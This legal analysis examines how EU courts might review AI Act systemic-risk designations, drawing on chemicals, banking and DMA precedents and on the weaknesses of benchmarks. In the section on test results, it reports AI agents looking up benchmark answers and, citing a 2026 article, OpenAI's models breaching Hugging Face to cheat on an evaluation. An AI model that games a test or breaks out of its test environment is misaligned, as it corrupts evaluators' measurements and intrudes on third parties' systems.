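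The university had imported the microscope from Japan for research in chemistry, biology and geology. Scientific instruments were exempt from duty unless a manufacturer in the Community made something of equivalent scientific value. German customs officials first let the microscope in free of duty, then demanded 31,110 marks. In 1983 the Commission decided that a Philips model was equivalent. When the university sued, Germany's Federal Finance Court doubted whether courts could still review such decisions only for manifest errors, and asked the Court of Justice whether the Commission's decision was valid.

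The Court of Justice left the Commission its discretion but held that the more discretion an authority has, the more the procedural guarantees matter. The authority must examine all the relevant aspects of the case carefully and impartially, hear the person concerned and give adequate reasons. The Court found that the Commission had not met any of these requirements.

The Commission failed to examine the case carefully because of the experts it relied on. It admitted that it always followed the opinion of a group of experts because it had no other source of information. Nothing showed that the group's members knew the fields in which the university would use the microscope, or that they had asked anyone who did. The Court declared the decision invalid without saying whether the two microscopes were equivalent.

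An AI developer could use the same argument if, for instance, the Commission relied on advisers with no background in biology when it found that a model could help someone make a pathogen.

### Coal-tar pitch

The most useful precedent for a technical challenge concerns coal-tar pitch, the residue left when coal tar is distilled. It is used mainly to bind electrodes for making aluminium and steel. In October 2013, following a Dutch proposal, the Commission classified it as highly toxic to aquatic life, among other hazards. Eighteen producers and industrial users challenged the aquatic toxicity classification.

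The scientific work came from the Risk Assessment Committee of the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). Industry had tested the pitch as a whole in water. The committee considered that approach the most suitable in principle but rejected the results, chiefly because the testers had not used ultraviolet light, which makes some of the pitch's constituents more toxic. It turned instead to a "summation method" for mixtures, set out in the EU's regulation on classifying chemicals:

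weighted sum = Σ (concentration of each highly toxic constituent × its multiplying factor).

The factor rises with the constituent's toxicity, and a substance belongs in the most toxic category if the sum reaches 25%. The committee applied the method to 16 constituents that together made up 9.2% of the pitch. The sum was 14,521%, or 581 times the threshold.

The method treats the constituents as if they dissolved completely in water. The committee had recorded in the same file that at most 0.0014% of the pitch dissolves. It had also acknowledged that its assumption was a worst case and probably overestimated the toxicity. The General Court asked the Commission and ECHA, in writing and again at the hearing, whether anyone had considered the pitch's low solubility. The two bodies could show only that the committee had looked at the solubility of each constituent in isolation. The judges found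 a manifest error and annulled the aquatic classification in October 2015. They had refused the companies' request for a court-appointed expert because they thought they could understand the science themselves.

Lawyers noticed the case. Krogerus' *Commission defeated on chemicals appraisal* (2016) mentions it as a possible turning point and says that challenging the chemicals regulators may have looked like a waste of time until then.

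In *Commission v Bilbaina de Alquitranes and Others* (2017), the Commission's main argument on appeal was that the regulation prescribed the method and left no room for extra factors. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument because the regulation did not prohibit the Commission from considering other factors, and the Commission's duty of diligence required it to consider any relevant ones, even if the rules did not list them. The EU had copied the method from a United Nations system, and according to that system's own guidance, rigid criteria work badly for some complex substances.

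The Court also used the figures to explain why solubility was relevant. The pitch exceeded the threshold by a factor of 581, but its real solubility was about 71,000 times lower than the method assumed, so the assumption could have decided the result. Dividing the sum of 14,521% by 71,000, a rough calculation that the Court did not make, gives about 0.2%, far below the 25% threshold.

The Commission complained that the General Court had acted as a scientist. The Court of Justice replied that the General Court had used the committee's own data to decide whether the Commission had considered everything relevant, which is a procedural question. The Court of Justice also treated the relevance of low solubility as a question of legal characterisation, which it could review on appeal. This gives a developer a way to bring part of a technical dispute before the Court of Justice.

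The ruling can also work against a company. The Court observed that applying the method automatically might understate the toxicity of a substance with few known constituents, so the authority must also consider unlisted factors that are unfavourable to the company. Few developers will have evidence as strong as the companies had in this case, where a figure in the authority's own file differed from its assumption by several orders of magnitude.

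### Titanium dioxide

Titanium dioxide is a white pigment used in paints, medicines, food and toys. In 2019 the Commission classified certain powder forms as suspected of causing cancer when inhaled, following a French proposal and the advice of the same ECHA committee. The advice relied heavily on one experiment, the Heinrich study, in which rats exposed to the powder developed lung tumours.

If animals inhale more dust than their lungs can clear, the overload itself may cause tumours, and the result says little about the substance. The committee therefore estimated how much space the particles had taken up in the rats' lungs:

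volume = mass ÷ density.

The committee used the density of individual particles. But particles this small tend to clump together, and the gaps in the clumps make them less dense. If the clumps were half as dense, the same mass would fill twice the space. The committee might therefore have underestimated the overload and trusted the study too much.

The General Court annulled the classification in November 2022 (T-279/20 and joined cases). It found that the Commission had made a manifest error in treating the study as reliable. It also found that the Commission had not shown an "intrinsic property" to cause cancer, as the regulation requires, because the harm came from particles accumulating in the lungs. France and the Commission appealed, arguing that the court had exceeded the limits of its review (Bergeson and Hutton, 2025, *European Court of Justice Upholds Decision Annulling Harmonized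 Classification and Labeling*).

Advocate General Ćapeta agreed with them in February 2025. In her view, the General Court had disagreed with how the experts assessed the factors before them, rather than finding that they had overlooked anything. Mondaq's *Titanium dioxide the court of justice upholds the annulment of TiO₂ classification* calls her recommendations bold and says they raised significant legal and regulatory concerns.

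On 1 August 2025 the Court of Justice agreed with the Advocate General about the General Court's reasoning but upheld the annulment, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification of titanium* (2025). The General Court should not have decided for itself whether the density figure was appropriate, because that required a scientific assessment. But it was entitled to find that the committee had left out a relevant factor, since the committee had never examined whether clumping affected its calculation. The Court did not rule on the dispute about intrinsic properties.

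The judgment confirms the courts' power to review technical reasoning, as Altius' *Titanium dioxide* says, but it also limits how far the General Court may go, and that limit is hard to locate. A judge who faults experts for ignoring clumping must already believe that clumping matters, which is itself a scientific view. The main difference from ruling that their figure is wrong is that the experts can still keep it, if they consider the overlooked factor and explain why it changes little.

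### Where the General Court went too far

In *Crédit lyonnais* (C-389/21 P) the same mistake cost the company its victory. The case was about a bank's leverage ratio, which is

leverage ratio = capital ÷ total exposure.

French banks must transfer part of the deposits in certain state-regulated savings accounts to the Caisse des dépôts et consignations, a public institution. A bank's claim on that institution counts as an exposure and lowers its leverage ratio, although the risk is small. EU law allowed the European Central Bank (ECB) to let banks exclude such claims from the calculation. In 2019 the ECB let the rest of the Crédit Agricole group exclude all of them but let Crédit lyonnais, a subsidiary, exclude only 66%.

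The ECB was concerned that savers could withdraw their money at once, while the public institution would repay Crédit lyonnais only after a delay. In the ECB's scenario, savers would withdraw between 10% and 30% of the deposits within five days. At 30%, the bank would have to pay out €5.4 billion and might have to sell assets at a loss to do so.

The General Court thought this far-fetched. People see these accounts as a safe place for money in a crisis, the French state guarantees them twice over, and the bank cannot put the money into risky assets. The ECB had based its scenario on a bank run that involved other kinds of deposit. The court annulled the restriction in April 2021.

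The Court of Justice set that judgment aside in May 2023. The General Court had given different weight to the factors the ECB had considered, without showing that the ECB's assessment was manifestly wrong. It had not found any factual mistake or missing information in the ECB's decision.

The Court then decided the case itself, in the ECB's favour. Because the ECB was making a forecast, it could rely on any scenario that was not implausible in the light of the available information, and it did not have to point to a past event with the same characteristics. Crédit lyonnais had evidence that deposits in some of these accounts had grown during past crises. The Court accepted the evidence but held that it did not make a sudden withdrawal "wholly implausible". EU legislation later allowed banks to exclude such claims without the ECB's permission, but this did not help the bank because the change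 took effect after the ECB's decision.

This precedent is unfavourable to AI developers, because much of the case for calling a model a systemic risk concerns harm that has not happened. It is also hard to reconcile with *Tetra Laval*, where the need to predict the future was a reason for closer review. This is partly because the laws differ. Under merger law, the Commission could block a merger only if it showed that competition would suffer, whereas under the banking rules the ECB was deciding whether a small remaining risk justified withholding an optional benefit. The AI Act is probably closer to the banking rules, since it is concerned with risk. A developer can still challenge the evidence behind a forecast, but it will struggle if it can show only that the harm is unlikely.

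### Scientific uncertainty and precaution

Authorities have more discretion when scientists do not yet know how serious a danger is. The main precedent is *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (T-13/99), which the General Court decided in September 2002. The case concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. The Council banned this use in 1998, fearing that resistant bacteria would spread from animals to people and make related human medicines less effective. Pfizer, the only producer, challenged the ban. The court upheld it, even though the EU's own scientific committee on animal nutrition had seen no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had raised the concern.

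The court applied the precautionary principle, under which an authority may act before the reality and seriousness of a risk are fully apparent. The authority still needs a scientific assessment that is as thorough as the circumstances allow, and enough evidence to show that the risk is not purely hypothetical.

The Council could also depart from its committee's opinion if it gave reasons of at least equal scientific quality, and the judges found that it had. If the AI Act's scientific panel advised that a model posed no systemic risk and the Commission designated it anyway, the developer could insist on reasons that matched the scientific quality of the panel's advice.

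It is less certain that the precautionary principle applies to AI models at all. Courts have used it mostly for health, food and the environment. In *Artegodan*, another 2002 case, the General Court described it as a general principle that also covers risks to safety. Those would include the dangers that AI regulators worry about most, such as help with making weapons. A developer could reply that the AI Act already strikes its own balance by defining systemic risk and allowing rebuttals, so the Commission should not get extra latitude.

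### Whether the review is too deferential

A provider with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million for breaching duties that apply only because its model has systemic-risk status. Some lawyers argue that manifest-error review is too light when a mistake about that status can be this expensive.

The argument draws on the right to a fair trial. In *Menarini* in 2011, the European Court of Human Rights treated a €6 million Italian competition fine as criminal, but held that an administrative authority could impose it if a court with full jurisdiction could then examine the law and the facts. Later that year the Court of Justice held in *Chalkor* and *KME*, two cartel cases, that the EU system meets this standard. It warned that judges may not use the Commission's discretion to avoid reviewing the law and the facts in depth.

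The Court could say that these cases are not relevant to a designation because it is not a penalty. But a developer generally cannot reopen its designation when the Commission later fines it, so the fine could rest on a finding about capabilities that judges have reviewed, at most, for manifest error.

Supporters of deference reply that the Treaties give these assessments to the institutions and that judges are not scientists, a theme of Advocate General Ćapeta's opinion. That is a fair point about the density of particles, but it is weaker for the AI Act than for chemicals. ECHA's committee gives its opinion from outside the Commission, whereas the AI Office is part of the Commission, which writes the guidelines, designates the model and imposes the fine. The AI Office's place inside the Commission is unlikely to change the formal standard of review, because the courts have tied deference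 to the complexity of the task, but it may make judges quicker to suspect that an examination was not impartial.

The Commission's loss rate does not show how closely judges review its economic assessments. Schrepel (2025), in *Mapping Reversals*, found that the Commission lost 24.6% of the antitrust cases that reached judgment during Margrethe Vestager's time as competition commissioner. Yet the EU courts overturned only one decision on abuse of dominance in those years. Both figures are hard to interpret because companies choose which decisions to challenge, and the Commission may lose because of a procedural or legal error.

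### Fines

Judges have far more freedom over fines. The AI Act, the DMA and the DSA give them "unlimited jurisdiction", so they can replace the Commission's figure with their own even if the Commission made no manifest error. They can also consider information that is not in the Commission's decision. A developer whose evidence arrived too late to affect its designation might therefore still use some of it to argue for a smaller fine, for example by showing that a breach created little danger.

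Because of this freedom, a company that challenges its fine risks having it increased. BASF challenged its fine for taking part in a vitamin cartel and in 2007 persuaded the Court of First Instance to annul part of the Commission's findings. But the court also withdrew a discount BASF had received for cooperating, and the fine rose from €34.97 million to €35.024 million.

The Court of Justice held in *Galp Energía* in 2016 that unlimited jurisdiction extends only to the amount of the fine. Judges apply ordinary review to the finding that the company broke the rules. Apart from a few points of public policy, they do not look for reasons to cut a fine on their own initiative, so the company has to raise its objections and support them.

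### The standard in the designation cases

The rulings on gatekeepers and very large platforms show little of this deference to technical expertise, mainly because the companies contested other issues. The classification in the right-hand column is an analysis of the disputes and does not come from the judges.

| Case | Disputed point | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | How strong a rebuttal must be | Law |
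| ByteDance | Whether its evidence was strong enough | Application of the law to facts |
| Meta (Messenger), Apple (App Store) | What counts as one service | Application of a legal category to facts |
| Meta (Marketplace) | Which period the Commission must look at | Law |
| Zalando | Who is an active recipient, and who must prove the number | Law and proof |
| Opera | How much weight to give Edge's small share of browser use | Partly law, partly assessment |
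| Amazon | Whether 45 million users is a defensible criterion | Policy choice of the legislature |

In ByteDance's case, the General Court of the European Union (2024) said the dispute was about whether the Commission had rejected the company's arguments "without committing any error". It did not limit itself to manifest errors, and the mistakes it found were ordinary ones that did not change the outcome. The Commission's advantage therefore came less from judicial restraint than from the burden of proof that the DMA puts on the company.

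Meta won its challenge over Marketplace mostly on a point of law. DeBandt's *Procedural rigor meets digital regulation* explains that the Commission decided what kind of service Marketplace was using data from 2020 to 2022, the three years that matter for the DMA's user thresholds. It should have looked at the situation on the day of the decision. By then Meta had limited the number of listings per user, which might have driven business sellers away. The General Court held that confusing the two periods was an error of law, so Meta did not have to show that the Commission's view of Marketplace was implausible. The same point would help a developer whose model had changed substantially between the Commission's tests and its decision.

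In Amazon's case, the General Court applied the "manifest error" test to the legislature. According to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission*, the court asked whether Parliament and the Council had made such an error in treating platforms of that size, including marketplaces, as capable of creating systemic risks, and found that they had not. Amazon accepted the user count, so the court had no assessment by the Commission to review.

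The Opera ruling came closest of the designation rulings to a dispute about weighing evidence, and the court let the Commission prefer relative usage to absolute numbers. But browser statistics are easier for a judge to follow than a finding about what an AI model can do, so the coal-tar, titanium dioxide and banking cases are a better guide to how a court would review such a finding. A developer would do well to present disputes about which models count as "the most advanced" as questions of law, and disputes about compute records as questions of fact, so that those cases govern as little of its challenge as possible.

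## Testing a finding about an AI model's capabilities in court

A developer is most likely to win a dispute about capabilities when its model is below the compute threshold, because the Commission must then justify a designation under Annex XIII without relying on the compute presumption. No EU court has reviewed such a decision, so how closely judges would examine one can only be inferred from the cases on chemicals, banks and platforms.

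### Law, fact and assessment in Annex XIII

To apply the criteria, the Commission has to interpret the AI Act, establish some numbers and decide what they mean. Judges would probably give it latitude mainly on the last task. The table divides each criterion on that basis, and the division is an inference.

| Annex XIII criterion | Probably full review | Probably review for manifest error |
|---|---|---|
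| (a) Parameters | The number, and whether it includes parameters that a model leaves idle for a given token | How much size says about ability |
| (b) Data set | The number of tokens | The quality of the data |
| (c) Compute | The records, and which work counts | An estimate from cost, time or energy use |
| (d) Inputs and outputs | Which types the model handles | The state-of-the-art threshold for each type |
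| (e) Benchmarks and evaluations | How many tasks the model solved | The choice of test and conditions, and what the score shows |
| (f) Business users | The count, and what "registered" and "made available" mean | Whether a model with fewer than 10,000 has a high market impact |
| (g) End-users | The count | How much it matters |
| Overall assessment | Whether the Commission considered all seven criteria | The weight it gave to each |

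Benchmark results are likely to be the hardest findings to test in court. A judge can count the tasks a model solved, but the count depends on which tools the testers allowed and how they marked the answers. Those choices are partly scientific, so the Commission would claim discretion over them. A developer might do better to accept the choice of test and question whether the Commission applied it consistently, since judges check the consistency of evidence even in a complex assessment.

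The meaning of "equivalent" to high-impact capabilities is a question of law, and the Act supports two readings. Article 51(1)(b) refers back to point (a), which concerns the most advanced models. Recital 111, as the European Commission reproduces it, refers instead to capabilities or an impact equivalent to those "captured by the set threshold". On that reading, a model would only have to be as capable as one trained with slightly more than 10^25 operations. Outside estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about twice that figure, so the recital could cover models far behind the current frontier.

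The developer has the better argument here. The Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* in 1998 that a preamble has no binding force and cannot justify departing from the articles. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also measure equivalence against high-impact capabilities, and reject the idea that these are a fixed level. But the test in the guidelines is whether a model is "amongst" the most advanced, which seems easier to meet than a requirement to match the best one. A court would have to decide how wide that group is.

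It would also have to decide whether the group includes unreleased models. A developer whose model is slightly behind the best released models would want to include them, because they would make its own model look less advanced. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model probably prevents this, since it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

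If the Commission relies on a model's reach instead of its abilities, the developer can cite Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards, *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025). They read the Annex XIII criteria together with the Act's definition of systemic risk, which they think covers only the most advanced models, though they consider that limit a defect in the law.

The same definition matters when the Commission turns from scores to assessing risk. It could argue that equivalent capabilities are enough and that it need not identify a particular danger. If it does identify one, the danger must be specific to high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues doubt that large-scale discrimination or systematic hallucination (a model's confident false statements) meets this condition. A decision based on those harms would face a legal objection that judges could examine in full. If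 the Commission instead found that a model could help carry out advanced cyberattacks, the developer would have to dispute the evidence.

### Weaknesses in test results

Under Recital 111, benchmarks for high-impact capabilities should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and associated systemic risk. A developer can therefore measure the Commission's tests against the Act's own standard.

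One weakness is contamination, which occurs when a model has already seen test questions or answers in its training data. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) studied a widely used programming test built from real software bugs. They showed models only the written description of each bug and asked which file contained it. The models were right up to 76% of the time on the test, but no more than 53% on software projects outside it. The difference suggests the models partly remembered the test material.

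Models with internet access can also look for answers during a test. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found AI agents searching for the benchmark on Hugging Face instead of solving the task. In 2026, OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

The Commission can reduce the risk of contamination by writing new tasks and keeping them private. It could also argue that the leading models have probably seen the same public tests, though this helps only if contamination raised all the scores by similar amounts. Cheating like that in the OpenAI case would be a poor defence for a developer. The score would be worthless as a measure of the intended skill, but breaking out of a test environment and into another company's systems demonstrates a more worrying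 skill.

Scores also depend on how testers prompt a model, which tools they give it and how they mark its work. Kapoor and colleagues found that longer reasoning lowered accuracy in most of their comparisons. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found a test that counted empty answers as successes, and estimated that design flaws in such benchmarks can misstate performance by up to 100% in relative terms.

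A developer could argue that the Commission's test results reflect its testers' skill rather than the model's capabilities. The Commission has a good answer in Annex XIII, which refers to a model's autonomy and "the tools it has access to". If customers routinely give a model a web browser and a programming environment, testing it without them would understate what it can do. The developer's objection is stronger if the testers spent weeks building software that no customer uses, although the Commission could still argue that a determined attacker would do the same.

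A third weakness is saturation. A test can no longer distinguish between the leading models once they solve nearly every task in it. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) created *Humanity's Last Exam* because models already scored above 90% on MMLU, an older test of academic knowledge. Suppose two models score 94% and 97% on a 200-task test. The weaker one makes twice as many mistakes, but the standard error of the 3-point difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is about 2 points, so the test does not reliably show which model is better.

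Benchmark saturation disadvantages whichever side has the burden of proof. In an Annex XIII case, the Commission must establish equivalence, and two similar scores near the maximum do not show that the models would perform similarly on harder tasks.

Finally, the most advanced models keep changing. A model that matches the leaders when the Commission tests it in March may be well behind them when the Commission adopts its decision in October, and the developer could then argue that the decision rests on an outdated comparison. The Commission could reply that a dangerous ability remains dangerous even when other models become more capable. That is a sensible policy argument, but it is hard to reconcile with a definition based on the most advanced models. Judges review the decision as of its date, so if other models pull ahead only afterwards, the developer's remedy is to request a reassessment.

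### Whether safeguards count

Filters and trained refusals can make a model safer to use without making it less capable. Annex XIII does not mention these safeguards. In its guidelines, the European Commission says existing or planned mitigations are not suitable grounds for excluding a model from the systemic-risk class, because the risks remain and the provider must keep managing them. That passage concerns rebuttals, but the reasoning applies equally to designations.

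The developer could reply by citing the coal-tar ruling, in which the Court of Justice required the Commission to consider relevant factors that the rules did not list. Article 52(4) allows the Commission to designate a model "as presenting systemic risks", and the definition of those risks includes reasonably foreseeable harm. The developer could argue that good safeguards are relevant because they make some harms less likely.

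The analogy has limits. The pitch's low solubility mattered because it affected toxicity, the property the Commission had to classify. Under Article 51(1)(b), the relevant property is equivalent capabilities or impact. A filter does not change what the underlying model can do, so it probably does not count against a finding based on capabilities. The argument for counting it is stronger if the Commission relies on impact and takes that to mean the harm a model causes rather than the number of businesses that use it.

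A filter around a chatbot is also part of the finished AI system, not the model. In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025) calls the Act's distinction between systems and models a regulatory blind spot, because systems built on risky models may escape meaningful oversight.

A measure that removes an ability is different, because it changes the evidence on capabilities. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered material relevant to biological weapons out of the training data for several small models. The models lacked the knowledge, and restoring it took extensive further training. But they could still use the information when someone supplied it in a prompt, as a search tool might. A developer that filtered its data could therefore rely on low biology scores, provided it also tested the model with the tools customers would use.

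### A model that scores 38% or 52%

Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^24 operations, 60% of the compute threshold. The model has 4,000 registered business users, too few for the presumption about reach to apply. The Commission designates it mainly because of a 200-task test of cyber skills. The model solved 104 tasks (52%) when the Commission ran the test, but only 76 (38%) when the developer ran it.

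The standard error of the difference is

√(0.38 × 0.62 / 200 + 0.52 × 0.48 / 200) ≈ 0.049,

or about 5 percentage points. The gap of 14 points is almost three times as large. If only luck separated the two runs, a gap of that size would occur roughly once in 200 comparisons.

This formula treats the runs as if they used different tasks. Both used the same 200, so the parties should also compare the results task by task. Suppose the Commission's run solved 42 tasks that the developer's run missed, and missed 14 that the developer's run solved. The standard error then falls to about 3.6 points, which makes luck an even less likely explanation for the gap and leaves the parties arguing about how to test the model.

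A single choice could account for the whole gap. Assume that the developer gave the model one attempt at each task, while the Commission gave it two and counted a success in either. If the model always solves 20 tasks, never solves 68 and has an even chance on each attempt at the other 112, the expected results are

one attempt: 20 + 112 × 1/2 = 76 tasks,

two attempts: 20 + 112 × 3/4 = 104 tasks.

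Both scores would then be accurate. Allowing two attempts makes sense if an attacker can easily try again, and allowing only one makes sense if a failed attack would alert the victim. Judges would probably let the Commission choose between the scores if it explained its choice, so the developer gains little by proving that 38% is a fair figure.

It should look instead at the comparison with the leading models. Suppose that the best of them scores as follows under the two methods.

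| | One attempt | Two attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The designated model | 38% | 52% |
| The leading model | 55% | 73% |

The designated model trails the leading model by 17 points with one attempt and by 21 with two. But the leading model's developer has published only the one-attempt score, 55%. If the Commission compares that with its own two-attempt score of 52% for the designated model, the two models seem nearly equal only because the methods differ. Evidence with this flaw cannot support a finding of equivalence, and a judge can see the flaw without knowing anything about cybersecurity.

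The Commission would have a much stronger case if the leading model also scored 55% with two attempts. Even then, a three-point gap on 200 tasks would not prove that the models are equally capable. Within two standard errors, the designated model could be anywhere from about 13 points behind to 7 points ahead. The Commission would need to state the largest gap it still regards as equivalent, and either use more tasks or point to other tests with similar results.

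For the finding to survive, the Commission's file should contain:

- the model version, instructions, tools, time limits, number of attempts and marking rules, with complete logs of the run;
- results for leading models under the same conditions, recent enough to describe the frontier on the date of the decision;
- reasons for allowing two attempts, and an explanation of why the developer's 38% does not change the conclusion;
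- checks for remembered or looked-up answers, covering the leading models as well;
- reasoning that connects this test to the overall finding, including the criteria that point the other way.

The finding would probably fail if the Commission made no comparison, because it would then have no evidence on the legal test. Given the titanium dioxide judgment, the finding might still stand despite an imperfect check for contamination if the Commission considered the problem and explained why it mattered little.

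Compute and reach both count against designation, so the Commission would be relying on the model's cyber capability alone. It could argue that a serious cyber threat is enough for systemic risk. The developer would reply that Annex XIII also requires the Commission to consider how many different tasks a model can perform, and that one test provides little evidence of this. Since no other criterion supports the decision, the Commission could not easily dismiss an error in the cyber test as harmless.

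### Evaluations by the Commission

The Commission could obtain its 52% figure by using the model as an ordinary customer does, or by demanding deeper access. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office may evaluate a model to check compliance with the Act when the information it has requested is insufficient, or to investigate EU-level risks from models with systemic risk. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

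Read literally, the second ground covers only models that already have that status. The Commission could rely on the first by saying it needs to check whether the developer should have notified it of the model. That argument would be plausible if the Commission suspected high-impact capabilities, but less so if it were interested only in the model's reach. In competition cases, the Commission may not use documents from an inspection if the courts annul the decision that ordered it. A developer could argue for the same rule here, but it should challenge the access decision within the time limit rather than wait for the designation.

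*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) provides that the European Commission can request access to source code, model weights (the trained parameters) and everything available to the developer's own employees. The developer may not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation, so the Commission could probably insist on testing the model without its usual filters.

The Commission may also require the developer to switch off any logging that would record the evaluation, as far as needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the work. This prevents the developer from studying the tests and training its model for them, but it may leave the Commission with the only record of the run. If the Commission's logs were incomplete, the developer could fairly say that nobody can check the score. Judges would have good reason to hold the missing records against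 the Commission, because it had stopped the developer from keeping its own.

The Commission may need outside experts, since its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, according to Stan. When it appoints independent experts, it must consider their links with any provider, including contracts during at least the previous 12 months. A developer may object to an expert, and the regulation lets the Commission end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria. A developer with a weaker objection should still raise it at the time, because it can later support an argument that the examination was not impartial.

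### The scientific panel's opinion

The scientific panel can advise on whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk class. It also helps develop benchmarks and evaluation methods, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Its support would strengthen the Commission's case, but the coal-tar case shows that judges will check an expert committee's reasoning against its own data. They might be especially careful if the panel had helped design the test it later relied on.

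A developer could also base an argument on the panel's rules. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), a simple majority of members must vote for a qualified alert, or 31 if all 60 seats are filled. When the panel obtains confidential information from a provider through the AI Office, only the members appointed to the task may see it, normally a rapporteur and two contributors. At least 28 of those voting for the alert might therefore not have seen the most important evidence.

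A developer could compare this with the Munich microscope case, where nothing showed that the experts had the knowledge they needed. The Commission would reply that large committees often rely on a few members to read the file, and that the AI Office makes its own assessment before acting. This reply is reasonable if the three members explained their findings to the others, but weaker if the designation decision only repeats the alert, especially as the AI Office has only two weeks to process one.

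Panel members may also carry out evaluations for the Commission. If this could affect a member's impartiality in a task already assigned by the panel, the Commission must give that task to someone else. A developer should therefore check whether the person who tested its model also helped write the panel's opinion.

### Party experts and court experts

The developer can attach its own experts' reports to its application. EU judges assess evidence freely and give more weight to a report if its author is independent and its method is clear. A report written for the lawsuit is admissible, but judges may give it less weight because the developer paid for it.

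An expert report is safest when it analyses material the Commission already had. For example, an expert could expose an error in the decision by showing that the Commission's logs record two attempts per task, while the leading model's published score was based on one. New test results are riskier, because the court may say that the developer should have run the tests earlier. The developer is in a better position than ByteDance was, because it does not have to rebut a presumption, but relying on that difference would be unwise.

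The judges can also appoint their own expert. The *Rules of procedure of the General Court* include expert reports among the court's measures of inquiry, the steps it can take to obtain evidence. Another measure is an inspection of the "place or thing in question", according to an earlier version of the rules quoted in Nordic Procurement Enforcement's *Measures of inquiry*, so judges could in principle watch a demonstration of the model.

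The EU courts rarely appoint experts, and refused to do so in the coal-tar case. The best-known case in which they did is *Wood Pulp*, where the Court of Justice commissioned expert reports on whether ordinary market conditions could explain why producers announced similar prices. In 1993, relying partly on those reports, the Court annulled the Commission's finding that the producers had coordinated the announcements.

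A court expert could do something similar in the invented case by running both models with one attempt and then with two. This would show whether the number of attempts explains the gap, without requiring judges to decide which method is better. The comparison would work only if the original models and test software were still available, possibly years after the decision. Both sides should preserve them, including any outside tools, since a later version of the model might behave differently.

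### Keeping model secrets

The developer may want to keep its secrets from interveners, and the Commission may want to keep the test tasks secret because publishing them would spoil the test and might help attackers. The developer may also have trouble examining the Commission's comparison with leading models if the results for those models are its rivals' trade secrets.

In fine proceedings, the European Commission normally lets outside lawyers and technical experts named by the developer read unredacted documents, but they may not pass on what they learn, even to the developer. They must also report any job they take with the developer or a competitor within three years of the investigation. These rules do not apply to designations, but they are a workable compromise, and a developer could ask for the same arrangement.

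Judges normally rely only on evidence that both sides have seen. If a document is confidential, the General Court weighs the need for secrecy against the other side's right to answer. It can require undertakings from those who read the document, or order a non-confidential summary. A separate procedure for information that affects the security of the EU or its member states allows the court, in exceptional cases, to rely on material that one side has not seen. This could become important for tests involving weapons or cyberattacks. If the Commission refused to show its evidence even to the judges, they would have to decide without it. The Court of Justice held this in 2013 in the second *Kadi* case, which concerned sanctions against a suspected supporter of terrorism.

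A summary would be enough for some disputes. The developer in the hypothetical case could show the mismatch if it knew that the leading model scored 73% with two attempts, and would not need to know how that model works. But its experts would need the tasks themselves to find out whether either model had been trained on them.

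## Challenges based on the right to be heard and the duty to give reasons

A developer can win in court if the Commission did not hear it properly or did not explain the decision, even without proving that the Commission misjudged its model. On 3 June 2026 Meta became the first company to overturn part of a gatekeeper designation, largely because the Commission had not explained its decision.

### The caps on Marketplace listings

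In *Meta Platforms, Inc. v European Commission* (2026), the General Court of the European Union describes how the Commission designated Facebook Marketplace, the part of Facebook where people advertise things for sale, as an "online intermediation service". Among other requirements, a service in this category must allow businesses to offer goods or services to consumers.

In January 2023 Meta stopped businesses in France and Germany from listing vehicles and property through their Facebook business pages. Businesses could still sell through personal profiles, and Meta did not formally identify which profiles belonged to them. The Commission therefore counted "power sellers", using a measure similar to one Meta had used internally. A power seller was someone who created at least 28 listings in any month of the year, with at least 80% of them in one category. On that measure, Marketplace had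 more than 100,000 business users in each year from 2020 to 2022, against a threshold of 10,000.

Meta announced in its notification of 3 July 2023 that it planned to cap listings on Marketplace. On 31 July it capped them at 20 a month in each category of items, and at five for vehicles, car parts and property. These caps were below the power-seller threshold of 28, so nobody could be a power seller any longer. Meta told the Commission on 3 August that the caps were in force, but the Commission still designated Marketplace on 5 September.

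In its decision, the Commission answered Meta's point by saying that changes made in 2023 did not matter, because it had to use information from 2020 to 2022. It added that people who posted 20 furniture listings or five property listings a month "could still be considered business users depending on the factual circumstances". It also described the caps as future limitations, although they had already applied for five weeks.

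### The date that counts

EU judges assess a decision's lawfulness on the facts and law as they stood when the institution adopted it. The General Court held that the three-year period the Commission had relied on matters only for the DMA's numerical thresholds. How to classify the Marketplace service is a qualitative question, and the DMA does not tie it to any past period.

The Commission must also have the most complete and reliable information possible when it decides. Its procedural rules for the DMA require a company to report material changes while the Commission is examining its notification. This requirement would make little sense if the Commission could ignore those changes. At the hearing, the Commission accepted that the 2023 changes were relevant.

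The same rule excludes evidence that postdates the decision. In the Messenger dispute, Meta relied on a later survey of social-network users, and the court held that the Commission could not be blamed for ignoring it.

### What the reasons must explain

The mistake about dates might have been harmless, because the Commission said it had considered the caps anyway. The court therefore examined the decision's reasoning about the caps.

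Article 296 TFEU requires EU institutions to give reasons for their acts. The reasons must not contradict one another, and they must show clearly how the institution reached its conclusion, so that the company can understand the decision and the court can review it. They do not have to address every fact and argument, and judges read them in context.

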